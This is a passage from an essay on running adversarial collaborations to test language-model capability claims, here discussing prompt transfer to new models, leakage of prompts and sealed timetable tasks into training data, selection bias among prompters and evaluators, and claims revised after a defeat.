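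This would be too strict as the main test of an ability, because good prompts don't always carry over to a new model, and a failure might only show that the old prompt no longer suits it. But the test would work well as an extra run. If the next model solves the timetables with both the winning prompt and a plain one, readers learn that the original limit is out of date and that the prompter's skill no longer matters much.

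### Prompts that end up in training data

Publishing every attempt means later models will probably train on the prompts. This can't affect the verdict on a model whose training ended before the trial, but it makes later comparisons harder. The arbiter could publish hashes of the prompts immediately, as Taelin's entrants did, and release the text after the follow-ups.

Similarly, if the arbiter runs the sealed timetables on a company's servers, the company has seen them, so nobody should treat them as secret again. A program can easily replace them with another hundred, but trials that depend on questions written by experts would need to keep some questions in reserve, which costs more.

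A developer could also train a model on thousands of similar timetables. Its success would be real, but it would be weak evidence that the model can plan in unfamiliar situations. To test that, prompters and evaluators would have to agree on a new kind of task.

### Prompters who want the model to win

People who volunteer to spend 20 hours on a ferry timetable probably believe that the model can solve it, which is useful because a prompter who expects failure may give up early. Their enthusiasm can't change the score, because the arbiter runs the test. They may still be bad at prompting, so they should first pass a short trial on another task. The evaluators could also choose one of the three prompters. Even a high score won't show what ordinary users would get.

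Selection bias may be worse among the evaluators. Isch and colleagues suspect that researchers who fear their theory will fail are the least willing to take part. They suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of the same view, who have less to lose. A critic who refuses to join could at least comment on the rules before the trial starts.

### Claims that shrink after a defeat

After losing, evaluators may say they had always meant something harder, as Taelin did when models solved his 7-symbol example. Prompters can likewise insist that a failed model needed only one more prompt. Kahneman expected adversaries to go back on their commitments in good faith, because the new explanation seems convincing to them.

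The protocol can't prevent this, and it shouldn't stop people from refining a claim when they learn something. But the verdict on the original claim should stand, and the revised claim needs its own test. Kahneman borrowed the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between theories that improve in response to unexpected results and theories that are only defended against them. He thought everyone except perhaps the theorist could eventually see which was happening.

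If the evaluators respond to a score of 91 by saying that real planning requires 4,000 boats, they can register that claim and predict a score. Readers can then check whether the evaluators chose 4,000 for a reason they had given before the first trial.
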